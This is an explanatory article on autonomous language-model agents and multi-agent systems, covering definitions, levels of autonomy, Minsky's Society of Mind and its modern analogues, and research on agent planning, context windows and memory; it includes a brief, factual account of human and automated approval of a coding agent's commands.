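# Autonomous agents built on language models, and societies of such agents

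## What an AI agent is and how agents came to work in groups

An AI agent is software that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, taking it and observing the result. In the agents that companies now sell, the actions are usually chosen by a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Programmers were the first to use such agents in large numbers, mostly to write and fix code. Since 2023, developers have also joined agents into groups.

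The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, so its test is whether the user can hand the job over. Anthropic defines them as systems in which the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's definition is easier to apply, since anyone who can read the code can see whether the model picks the next step or a programmer fixed it in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses a definition close to Anthropic's, excluding any system without a loop of planning, acting and observing.

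### Chatbot, workflow, agent

Suppose the owner of an online shop notices that some invoices have the wrong date, and she wants someone to find and fix the fault in the shop's program.

A language model alone cannot do this. It takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the shop's whole program may well not fit. In a chatbot, a person does everything else. The owner pastes in a page of code, the model suggests a correction, and she copies it back, runs the program and reports what happened. If the fault is in a file she never pasted, the model can only guess at the cause.

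A programmer could automate the copying with a script that sends each complaint to the model and asks which file looks responsible, sends that file back with a request for a correction, runs the program's tests and emails the outcome to the owner. This is a workflow. The model does skilled work inside it, but the order of the steps never changes, so if the model names the wrong file at the start, the script still asks it to correct that file, even though nothing is wrong with it.

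An agent gets the same complaint but no script, so the model chooses each step as it goes. An ordinary program called the harness passes the model the owner's request and a list of tools for searching, reading and changing files and running commands. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that the harness can carry out, such as a search for "invoice date". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's context window, and the model produces its next call. The agent might read two files, place a test order at 11:30 p.m. and get an invoice with the next day's date, because one part of the software keeps London time and another keeps Paris time. It then changes a line and runs the tests. One test fails because another part of the software relied on the mistake, so the agent repairs that part too, runs the tests again and stops.

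Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, recommends agents for open-ended problems like this one, where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. For well-defined jobs, a workflow is more predictable and generally costs less. An agent's mistakes can also compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a hundred-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if the mistakes were independent and it never caught one. This is less of a problem in program repair, because a failed test exposes the mistake at once and the agent can try again. Reid and colleagues point to law and long-range planning as harder cases, because checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer and a long plan may have no right answer to check it against.

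Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect each other's actions or information. They can do this through messages or through a shared medium such as the shop's code repository, where one agent finds changes another has made. For the invoices, an orchestrator agent might have one subagent examine the code that prints them and another go through the order database, then combine their reports. Even if both subagents run the same model in the same harness, each has its own context window, so what one reads reaches the other only through a message or a file.

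### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy depends on who chooses the steps, who sets the goal, and whether someone must approve the actions before they take effect. The shop owner sets the goal in every version above, but she may or may not want to see each command before it runs.

Engineers have graded the independence of machines for decades. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the practice began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment at a distance, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels and named each after the part that the user still plays. For the invoices they would look something like this:

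| Level | The user's role | What happens about the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A programmer hunts for the fault herself, and the agent suggests a line of code when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work, and she can take over the agent's share at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her views, for example on which time zone the shop should use |
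| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to her only when it needs a password or is about to put the repair live |
| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and press an emergency stop, and that is all |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a developer's decision and need not rise with the capability of the model. A very strong model stays at a low level if its harness makes it consult the user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. A program that runs unsupervised in the background all day has a lot of autonomy, even if it can only call a calculator. The user can also be another agent, as when an orchestrator directs subagents. In a team made up only of level 1 agents, every agent would be waiting for an operator.

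Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from checking every action to watching for problems.

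Where approval prompts stayed on, users approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all of those commands may have been harmless. But Anthropic also paid for a study in which 1,053 testers each saw one plainly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, where people may well take more care. Since August 2026, the automated check has replaced the user as the default approver of actions in new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. The prompts return if the check refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

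### What "agent" meant before language models

Most of this vocabulary is older than language models. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) reviewed a field that was already active but whose researchers were unsure how to define "agent". They cited the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI, and they worried that "agent" might become a noise word. Their own minimal definition has four properties: an agent works without people directing it, interacts with other agents, responds to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. One of their examples is the softbot, a program that, much like a coding agent in 2026, issued commands to an operating system such as Unix and learned about its surroundings from the replies.

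The decisions, though, came from plans that people had written. In a belief-desire-intention system, a leading classical design, the agent's beliefs about the world, its goals and the plans it has committed to are all explicit entries that a programmer can inspect. Such an agent, working on the shop's program, might hold the belief "invoice test fails" and the goal "all tests pass", look through a library of plans for one that fits, and carry it out. If nobody has written a plan for time zones, the agent has nothing to try. In a narrow field this could be good enough for serious trials. Rao and Georgeff (1995) described OASIS, an air-traffic system then under test at Sydney airport, which helped controllers manage the flow of arriving aircraft. Its main components were separate agents that each solved a part of the problem, so groups of agents are not new either.

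People were suspicious then, as they are now, of talk about machines having beliefs and goals. Wooldridge and Jennings quote Yoav Shoham, another computer scientist, who says a light switch can coherently be described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description gains us nothing, because we already understand how a switch works, but the same language starts to be useful for a system too complicated to follow in detail. Reid and colleagues use it this way. They say an agent "plans" when it produces output that people would associate with planning if a human had written it, and they make no claim about the underlying process.

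A language model replaces the library of plans with general knowledge from its training text. That text covered time zones, invoices and many programming mistakes, so the model can propose a repair that nobody wrote in advance. Designers of classical agents also had to agree on formal languages for the messages between agents, whereas agents built on language models can write to one another and to people in ordinary English.

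Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare the new agents with the classical ones and find the new ones less reliable. Developers could trace the reasoning of an explicit, rule-based system step by step. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and sometimes it invents facts. A correction typed into the context window lasts only for that session, because it doesn't change the underlying model. English is also ambiguous, a problem that the formal languages were meant to avoid. The paper also reports a complaint from within the classical field that many so-called multi-agent systems lack real autonomy and real social interaction, because developers often train the models inside them to answer a user's requests rather than to interact with other agents. Classical theory alone cannot determine whether that matters for getting work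 done.

### From tool use to teams, 2022 to 2026

Agents built on language models have a short history. In 2022, researchers were beginning to let models use tools in the middle of a task. One influential method from that year was ReAct, in which the model alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking an action, such as looking something up. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) includes ReAct among the foundations of the field.

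AutoGPT followed in March 2023. It was an open-source program by the developer Toran Bruce Richards that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and the model divided it into subtasks and worked through them. It became famous within weeks, but users soon found that it tended to repeat steps without making progress. CAMEL, MetaGPT and AutoGen, released the same year, were frameworks in which several agents exchanged messages, often in roles such as product manager and engineer. Newer agents have since replaced these early systems. They still run in a loop much like AutoGPT's, but their models can stay on task for longer than those of 2023.

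Agents became more capable as the models behind them improved. Reid and colleagues date the rapid improvement from late 2024 and attribute it to training models for agent work by having them practise tasks whose results a program can check. Anthropic released a first version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released its own, Codex, in May. Many of the most advanced agents of that year, including Claude Code, still ran as a single conversation. By February 2026 Anthropic was describing multi-agent systems that operated for hours without human intervention.

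Such long runs were unusual. Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than just over 45 minutes. A few months earlier, that cutoff had been under 25 minutes. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic's outside customers made through its API, and no other field had a comparable share.

Groups of agents have spread unevenly. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that few organisations were connecting agents on purpose. Coding was the exception, since commercial coding products already started subagents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Elsewhere, agents that served different employees could still interact by accident when they edited the same document or calendar. By late 2026, some teams had a thousand agents.

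Systems ranging from the office assistant to the team of a thousand agents raise three open questions. The first is how people build them, from the single loop up to the connections between agents. The second is what a group can do that one agent with the same amount of computation could not. The third is whether deploying agents in very large numbers, in something like Marvin Minsky's idea of the mind as a society of simple parts, changes what AI can do or only gets more of the same work done.

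## Minsky's society of mind and its language-model versions

Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist at MIT and one of the founders of AI research, set out in *The Society of Mind* (1986) to explain how intelligence can come from parts that have none. He pictured the mind as a vast number of small processes, which he called agents, each doing something so simple that it needs no thought. Singh's guide to the theory, *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), compares one of these agents to a subroutine in a computer program. The same word now also describes something very different, such as a coding agent of 2026 that can read an error message and propose a repair.

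Whenever an agent in Minsky's account had to do anything complicated, he replaced it with a group of simpler agents. Otherwise, he wrote, the theory would end up like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside.

The idea grew out of a robot that Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students made in the late 1960s by connecting a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer. The robot was meant to build with children's blocks, but no single method worked well by itself. The camera alone could rarely make out the shape of a block, so they added programs to check by touch, to watch for obstacles while the hand moved, and to confirm that each planned step had happened. The robot eventually needed hundreds of these programs. Singh contrasts this with the usual view of the time, expressed in 1962 by Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI, that a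 problem solver should be "a single personality" exploring its goals one after another.

### Builder and its parts

One of Minsky's examples is a child stacking blocks. The agent in charge, Builder, only turns on three other agents. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Adding a block is too big a job for one agent, so Add turns on Find, Get and Put. Find relies on See to pick out a block. Get uses Move and Grasp to bring the hand to the block and close it, and Put uses Move and Release to leave the block on top. The division continues down to the agents that work the muscles.

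Even this leaves out most of what a child knows. If Find simply chose the nearest block, the hand might pull one from the bottom of the tower. To an adult, not doing that is common sense, but the robot's builders had to work out how to prevent it, and Minsky says no one knows exactly how human minds avoid the mistake.

Builder itself contains only a few switches and no knowledge of towers, yet seen from the outside, it clearly knows how to build one. Minsky calls Builder an agent when we look at it as a simple part that turns other parts on and off, and an agency when we look at what it achieves with all the parts below it. He compares this to a box made of six boards, which can hold a mouse although no single board can, because each board blocks one direction. Similarly, a list of Builder's parts wouldn't explain its skill, which depends on which agents turn on which others.

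The connections need not form a neat hierarchy. Suppose one block hides part of another, and See can't tell whether there are two blocks or three. Move could push the front block aside, but Move needs See to check that the hand won't hit anything. Each then works for the other, so neither can be in charge. Minsky thought that agents could work in loops like this if they could temporarily remember what they were doing before being interrupted.

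### Conflict, and why new managers matter

Children also like knocking towers down, so Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. Builder and Wrecker both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All of these belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. Builder and Wrecker can conflict when the tower is already high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder.

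According to Minsky's principle of noncompromise, the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. The dispute over the tower first weakens Play-with-Blocks. If it goes on, it also weakens Play, and Sleep, which has been getting stronger all evening, may take over. Wrecker can still destroy the tower, because that takes only one kick. Minsky suggests this may be why a child who has to stop playing sometimes smashes the tower before leaving.

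He defends this harsh rule by pointing out that tiny agents can't know enough to negotiate. Larger agencies might manage it. For example, Wrecker could wait for one more block because a taller tower makes a louder crash. Singh reads the principle more broadly. When two answers conflict, a manager can treat the conflict as a sign to bring in an agent with a different point of view, instead of averaging the answers.

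The psychologist Jean Piaget found that when someone pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one, most young children think there is now more water. Minsky, following Papert, explains this with three agents. Tall answers "more" because the water is higher, Thin answers "less" because it is narrower, and Confined answers "same" because no water came in or went out. A young child's mind consults them in a fixed order, with Tall first, so the child says "more".

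An older child has the same three agents but also two new managers, Appearance, which is in charge of Tall and Thin, and History, which is in charge of Confined. Tall and Thin contradict each other, so Appearance gives no answer, which lets History answer "same". The child did not need to learn anything new about water. This illustrates what Minsky calls Papert's principle, that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing skills a person already has. The grouping matters, because the child would do worse than before if one manager were in charge of both Tall and Confined.

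When a visiting psychologist tried the test on Minsky's five-year-old daughter Julie, she said that one jar looked as if it had more, but that he should ask her twin brother, because "He has conservation already."

### Remembering and self-monitoring

Minsky also needed to explain memory without assuming a clever part that looks things up. He proposed agents called K-lines, short for "knowledge-lines". When someone solves a problem, a K-line attaches itself to the agents active at that moment. Activating the K-line later reactivates those agents and puts the mind into something like its earlier state. Minsky's student Kenneth Haase compared this to repairing a bicycle with red paint on your hands. Every tool you use gets a red mark, and next time you can start by getting out the red tools.

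A perfect K-line would bring back the old situation so completely that the person would forget the present one. Minsky therefore suggests that K-lines attach firmly at a middle level of detail and only loosely above and below it. When the child grows up and wants to build a house, Find, Get and Put are still useful, but the old way of grasping a small block and the old rule for deciding when a tower is finished are not. K-lines can also attach to other K-lines. A new K-line for the memory of Jack flying his kite needs only three connections, to the K-lines for Jack, for flying and for kites, instead of thousands. This loses some details but makes the memory easier to adapt.

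Minds also get stuck, so Minsky imagined a brain divided into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world. The B-brain has no connection to that world and can only sense and influence the A-brain. It might detect that the A-brain keeps repeating itself and interrupt it without understanding the task, much as a management consultant can help a firm without knowing its trade. AutoGPT could have benefited from a similar monitor. But interrupting repetition can be a mistake, because some tasks require it, such as adding up a long column of figures. Minsky suggests that interference from a B-brain could be why people find such work boring. He also warns that the whole system might become unstable if the two parts watch each other too closely.

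### Can anyone test it or build it?

Critics usually complain that the theory is not really science. In *Minsky Society of Mind at 40*, the blogger dyb (2026) counts 270 essays in the book and no experiments, equations or data, and says that reviewers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* treated it as philosophy in 1991.

Minsky's treatment of the water jars shows why critics find the theory hard to test. He imagines a psychologist objecting that very young children can already count and have some idea of quantity, which seems to contradict Piaget. Minsky answers that Papert's explanation would lead us to expect a child to have a skill and not use it. That is a fair answer, but if the child lacked the skill, the theory could explain this too, by saying that the child had not yet developed the right agent. It is difficult to think of a result in this experiment that would count against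 the theory.

Programmers have not had much more success. Singh, who greatly admired the book, found few attempts to implement much of it. Minsky scattered the mechanisms across many short essays and left most of the details to others. Some fragments did become programs. Derivational analogy, a method that came directly from K-lines, solves a new problem by replaying the whole search that solved an old one, including the dead ends. Robert Hearn used several of Minsky's simple elements to direct a simulated robot, and later built on that work in a programming language based on K-lines. Meanwhile Soar, an architecture from Newell's side of the argument, used a small set of general mechanisms and went through a series of working versions. Blackboard systems, in which specialist programs cooperate through a common store, combined different methods, but nobody had built one with thousands of specialists.

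Minsky had anticipated the demand for details. In a 1977 passage that Singh quotes, he wrote that the details of a theory "will miss the point" if machines that use it can't be made to think. He believed that the field first needed better ideas about how a whole mind is organised. Singh defends the book as ahead of its time. It covered learning, language, perception and action together, while AI was splitting into subfields whose researchers shared little technical vocabulary.

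This explains why few people tried the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is right. Language models have since made it harder to defend. Minsky held that intelligence comes from a great diversity of mechanisms and not from any single principle, yet a language model gets most of its abilities from one kind of network and one basic training task, continuing text. His supporters can reply that training may create many specialised mechanisms inside the network, which would still form a society even though nobody designed its members.

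### Societies that talk to one another

Language models also made it easier to build something researchers could call a society of mind. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) revived Minsky's phrase for groups of neural networks that query one another in ordinary language, and called such an exchange a "mindstorm". The work also drew on a 2015 idea from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the team, that one network could learn a task faster by learning to send useful queries to another that had already learned something relevant. In the earlier work the queries were strings of numbers. When they are in English, a new member can join without a new interface, and people can follow the discussion or take part.

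The team tried its societies on seven kinds of task:

- answering questions about images
- captioning images
- writing prompts for an image generator
- generating 3D models
- finding a moment in a first-person video
- embodied AI, in which a system acts in physical surroundings
- general language tasks

The clearest result came from the questions about images. One question was how many suitcases in a photograph had tags. A language model called the organiser reduced this to a simpler question and put it to three vision models, each with different training. It used their answers to choose its next question, and after a fixed number of rounds it summarised the conversation. A second language model, the leader, read the summary and chose the final answer. Zhuge and colleagues call this arrangement a monarchy. It scored 67.42% on a standard set of questions, compared with 60.3% for the best single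 model tested. Accuracy also rose gradually as the number of vision models increased from one to three.

In the democratic version, the vision models could see one another's answers and vote on them, but this did worse than the monarchy. The researchers guessed that the vision models were too poor at language to vote well, and that stronger models might change the result. The monarchy's advantage over a single model is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from the extra computation of running five models over several rounds rather than from the organisation.

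The largest society had 129 members and wrote prompts for an image generator. Its 26 "artists" were each a group of three language models instructed to work in a particular style, such as Cubism. Fifty "critics", playing professions such as lawyer, voted on the artists' proposals, and the winning prompt went to the image generator. The researchers thought the images generally looked more artistic than those from the original prompts, but did not measure this systematically. All the members except the image generator were copies of one language model, GPT-3.5.

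More discussion did not always help. In the 3D task, three critics each described a different view of an object, and a leader used their descriptions to improve the prompt. The researchers saw no significant improvement after two rounds. For image captions they ran ten rounds, and the society scored 20.6 on a measure of similarity to the original newspaper text, against 11.3 for one vision model. But discussion can't supply facts that no member has. Given a photograph from a *New York Times* article about the destruction in Port-au-Prince, the society wrote a long caption about a hurricane in "an unknown city".

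Zhuge and colleagues hoped for much larger societies, with billions of members, some of them human. They also proposed economies in which agents pay one another for useful services.

### Societies inside one model

A single model may be able to generate a debate without other models. Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, often produce text that reads like a conversation. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote, "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene," while working on a chemistry problem. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this internal dialogue partly explains why such models reason well.

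They collected the written reasoning of two reasoning models and four ordinary ones on 8,262 problems. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking a question and answering it, changing perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family, to contain a question followed by an answer, and about 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. These figures allow for the difficulty of the problem and the length of the text, so the differences aren't just due to reasoning models writing more.

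A language model may not be a reliable judge of how many voices are in a text, so the researchers tested it on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86). It attributed 82% of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers, and 69% in debates with four. This is good evidence that the judge can separate real speakers, but it can't show that a model's reasoning contains separate speakers, because there is no true answer to compare with in that case. The definitions are also broad. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict between perspectives, although a person working alone might say the same on noticing a mistake.

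The steering experiment was a more direct test. Kim and colleagues used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into 32,768 features, and chose one that is active on words such as "Oh!" in conversation. They then added this feature to the internal activity of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 as it attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common.

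Something about this feature improves the model's reasoning, but it may not be the conversation. Steering randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than steering random non-conversational ones, so most of the gain seems specific to the feature for surprise. Boosting that feature might help by making the model check its work, and the model did check its results much more often. But the researchers estimate that extra checking and similar strategies explain only about a fifth of the effect. The results of suppressing the feature also fit their account poorly. Conflicts between perspectives fell by slightly more than boosting had increased them, yet accuracy fell only to 23.8%.

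The researchers also tested whether dialogue would appear without anyone asking for it. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward depended mostly on correct answers and slightly on correct formatting. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and the model's reasoning contained more questions and more conflict. By step 120, the judge found two distinct characters in the reasoning, which referred to themselves as "we". Changes of perspective became less common after about step 160, as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation between the characters hardly increased, so their exchanges were mostly competitive.

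In a further experiment, some models learned from example solutions written as dialogues before this training, and others learned from solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps, the dialogue version of Qwen had reached about 38%, compared with 28% for the single-voice version. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the dialogue version was at 40% after 150 steps and the single-voice version at 18%. But a Qwen model that had seen no examples eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly sped up learning. The dialogues may also have contained more false starts and corrections than the single-voice solutions, in which case a single voice that corrected itself might have helped just as much.

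Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these training experiments used simple tasks and models with only three billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). The experiments did not compare a model's internal dialogue with a discussion between separate agents. If anything, the results suggest that one model can get some of the benefits of discussion without other agents.

### How far the analogy holds

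Minsky was trying to explain where intelligence comes from, so he had to build his theory from parts that had none. The members of a language-model team can already write a program or summarise a contract, so his theory gives no particular reason to expect ten of them to be cleverer than one. Singh had already warned readers not to picture Minsky's society as a human community, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are specialists. In this respect, language-model agents are more like people than like Minsky's agents.

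The members of such a team may also be too alike. The two subagents that investigated the shop's invoices could be copies of one model with different instructions. It helps that they read different files, but if the model is wrong about time zones, both copies will be too. The artists and critics in the society of 129 had the same limitation. The three vision models that answered questions about suitcases were closer to what Minsky had in mind, because they had learned different things in different ways.

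Language-model agents also differ from Minsky's in that they can converse. Minsky thought that most pairs of agents in a mind can't communicate at all. The agent Grasp, for example, does so few things that hardly anything in the agent See corresponds to them, so there is nothing to translate. In Singh's account, agencies in Minsky's society may most often communicate without sending messages. When one agency changes its description of a thing, the matching descriptions in other agencies change too. Coding agents that find one another's changes in a shared repository are closer to this than agents that debate in English.

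Builder turns on the same agents in the same order every time, so it is more like the fixed script that emailed the shop owner than like an orchestrator, which decides how to divide up a task it may never have seen before. The B-brain has a closer modern counterpart in the automated check that approves Claude Code's commands, since both watch another system and can stop it. But the check looks for danger, which requires knowledge of what a command would do in the outside world, and a B-brain has no such knowledge.

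The best match for Minsky's mindless agents may be inside a single network. Zhuge and colleagues remark that any ordinary neural network could in principle count as a society of mind, because it consists of many simple connected neurons. In the steering experiment, boosting one feature activated hundreds of others, which looks a little like what a K-line does. The "voices" that Kim and colleagues describe are less like Minsky's agents, because each reasons in whole sentences.

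Papert's principle carries over more easily than the rest of the theory because it doesn't depend on how simple the members are. When the three vision models got a vote, accuracy fell even though their skills hadn't changed. Similarly, a child would misjudge the water if the wrong manager controlled Tall and Confined.

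## How a single agent plans, acts and remembers

Unlike the parts of Minsky's Builder, each agent in a language-model team can do useful work alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as having four parts. Its reasoning policy is the language model. Its action space is the set of tool calls it can make, meaning every tool in the harness with every setting the tool accepts. Its memory is what it keeps from earlier steps. Its decision function takes the history of the task so far and returns the next action. In practice, the model reads the history, writes out some reasoning and ends with a tool call.

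A run begins with a history h₀ that contains only the task. At each step t, three things happen:

- aₜ = π(hₜ): the decision function π chooses an action from the history.
- oₜ = E(aₜ): the environment E, such as a database or a folder of code, returns an observation.
- hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ): the update function f adds the action and the observation to the history.

The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or tokens.

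The model's parameters normally don't change during a run, so its only record of its earlier work is the text in its context. The environment does change, and parts of that text can become outdated. After the agent edits a file, a command it ran earlier may return a different result, and an old observation in the history may no longer be true.

### Six turns with an unfamiliar database

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave agents a database of Amazon product reviews and 40 questions about it. They deliberately made the database confusing, with obscure table names and prices in cents for electronics but dollars for everything else. An agent could make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score was the fraction of these that it left unused.

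Suppose the question is the average price of the electronics products that have at least one verified review. A run might go like this (the replies are made up):

| Turn | The agent's query | What the database returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the tables | Names such as g1_items, g2_items and g2_reviews, but nothing about electronics |
| 2 | Show five rows of g1_items | Shampoos and face creams, at prices such as 12.99 |
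| 3 | Show five rows of g2_items | Headphones and cables, at prices such as 2499 |
| 4 | Show five rows of g2_reviews | A column called vrf that contains only 0s and 1s |
| 5 | Average the prices of the g2 items that have a review with vrf = 1 | 4180 |
| 6 | Look up an ordinary phone cable | 899 |

After turn 5 the agent could have answered "$4,180", but that is far too much for headphones and cables. Turn 6 makes it fairly clear that these prices are in cents, so the agent answers $41.80. It has used six of its 15 queries, so it scores 60%. An agent that remembered what it had learned could answer the next question about electronics with one query and score 93%.

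### Planning and checking

The agent took turn 6 in response to the surprising result of turn 5, so no plan written at the start would have included it. In 2022, ReAct encouraged this kind of behaviour by having the model write out its reasoning. A line such as "4180 is too high for cables, so the prices may be in cents" becomes part of the history and influences the next query. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of how agents decline over long runs, used an unmodified ReAct loop because that is what developers still deploy.

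Longer jobs benefit from a written plan. An agent that has to move the online shop to a new payment company might list the work as finding every place where the program charges a card, replacing each one, running the tests and updating the instructions for staff. With the list, the model can still see what remains to be done after fifty pages of test results. The agent also has to revise the list as it learns more. If it discovers that refunds go through a separate system, it has to add a large part of the job that the original list missed.

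When a whole attempt fails, the agent can try again with a record of what went wrong. Reflexion, an early method that Plaat and colleagues list alongside ReAct, had the model write a comment on its failed attempt, then included that comment in the context window for the next attempt.

The value of such comments depends on the evidence behind them. A failed test or a surprising price gives the agent new information, but a request to think again does not. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous systems, points out that models asked to reconsider their answers sometimes replace correct ones with wrong ones. Experiments can hide this problem if they use the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, which an agent at work cannot do. The paper therefore recommends counting both the mistakes that self-correction fixes and the correct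 answers it spoils.

In 2023, programmers had to write much of this behaviour into the harness, using one prompt to request a plan, another to request criticism, and a rule for when to retry. Reinforcement learning has since moved much of it into the model. The small model that Kim, Lai and colleagues trained on number puzzles began to check its own work without being prompted to. Training for agent work applies reinforcement learning to whole runs, so it can strengthen habits such as rereading a file or giving up on a failed approach. The harness can then be quite simple, though it must still run the tools and enforce the limits.

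### What fits in the context window

An agent's context window contains its instructions, descriptions of its tools, the user's request and then everything that has happened so far. Tool results usually take up most of the space. A single test log can run to thousands of lines, though the agent may need only two of them.

An agent's performance can get worse long before the window is full. To produce each new token, the model assigns a weight to every earlier token in the window and combines them according to these weights. The weights in each calculation add up to one, so any weight on irrelevant text leaves less for the relevant lines. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* summarises tests of long contexts, which generally find that models make effective use of much less text than the advertised window. According to *The Hitchhiker's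 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), typical symptoms are that an agent forgets which files it has read, or retries an approach it has already recorded as a failure.

The decline varies by model. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test with questions about full-length novels, most models became less accurate as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro maintained its performance. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), which tests agents on puzzles with very long histories, Grok 4.1 still scored above 50 with two million tokens of context.

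Developers have several ways to keep the window from filling up, and each can lose something:

- The harness can replace old steps with a summary. If the summary of the database run said only "average price 4180", the fact that prices are in cents would be gone.
- The agent can write its findings to a file. This keeps every detail, but the agent must later remember that the file exists and open it.
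- A retrieval system can search a store of past observations and return those that best match the current situation. It may miss a note that matters but uses different words.
- A subagent can do part of the work in its own context window and return only its conclusion, in which case the orchestrator never sees the evidence.

Retrieval has many variants. The simulated townspeople called generative agents also ranked their memories by how recent and important they were. Whether retrieval helps seems to depend on how much of the past the task requires. The puzzles in *AgentLongBench* could require every earlier clue, and missing one could break the deduction. One memory system did slightly better than the plain context window on short histories (32,000 tokens) but fell behind as the histories grew. A question about a novel may need only a few passages. On such questions, accuracy fell least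 with length when the model could search the book repeatedly, although a model able to handle the whole book could do better still when given all of it.

### Carrying lessons to the next task

Even an agent that remembers everything may not learn much from it. Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory system on six kinds of work, including the review database, sales forecasting and poker. Each kind was a series of related problems with something to discover along the way, such as the unit of the prices. Since a strong model might score well without learning anything, they ran each system both with its earlier experience and with a fresh start on every problem. They then calculated

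gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (best possible score − score without).

If an agent averages 0.40 with fresh starts and 0.55 with experience, and the best possible score is 1, its gain is 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, achieved roughly that, gaining 25.4%. It gained 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes in a notepad instead. ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost about $63 per run, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with a plain history.

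Asawa and colleagues reasonably conclude that dedicated memory systems do not solve the problem, but their results don't show that plain history is always better. With GPT-5.4, plain history gained 20.1% and Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves memories automatically, gained 20.2%, though both figures were quite uncertain. The series were also short, with only tens of problems each, which favours a method that keeps everything.

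Halfway through the database series, the researchers renamed the tables and changed the format of some columns. Some of the failures came from agents sticking to their early beliefs, which they often did even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In a series of epidemiological studies, the agents learned almost nothing and seemed to follow accidental correlations. The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

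A correct lesson can also hurt an agent's performance when applied to the wrong kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents stored instructions learned from repairing code. When an agent retrieved only instructions from the same family of tasks, its average score was 0.055 higher than when it never updated its memory and 0.063 higher than when it used one shared memory for everything, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no updates.

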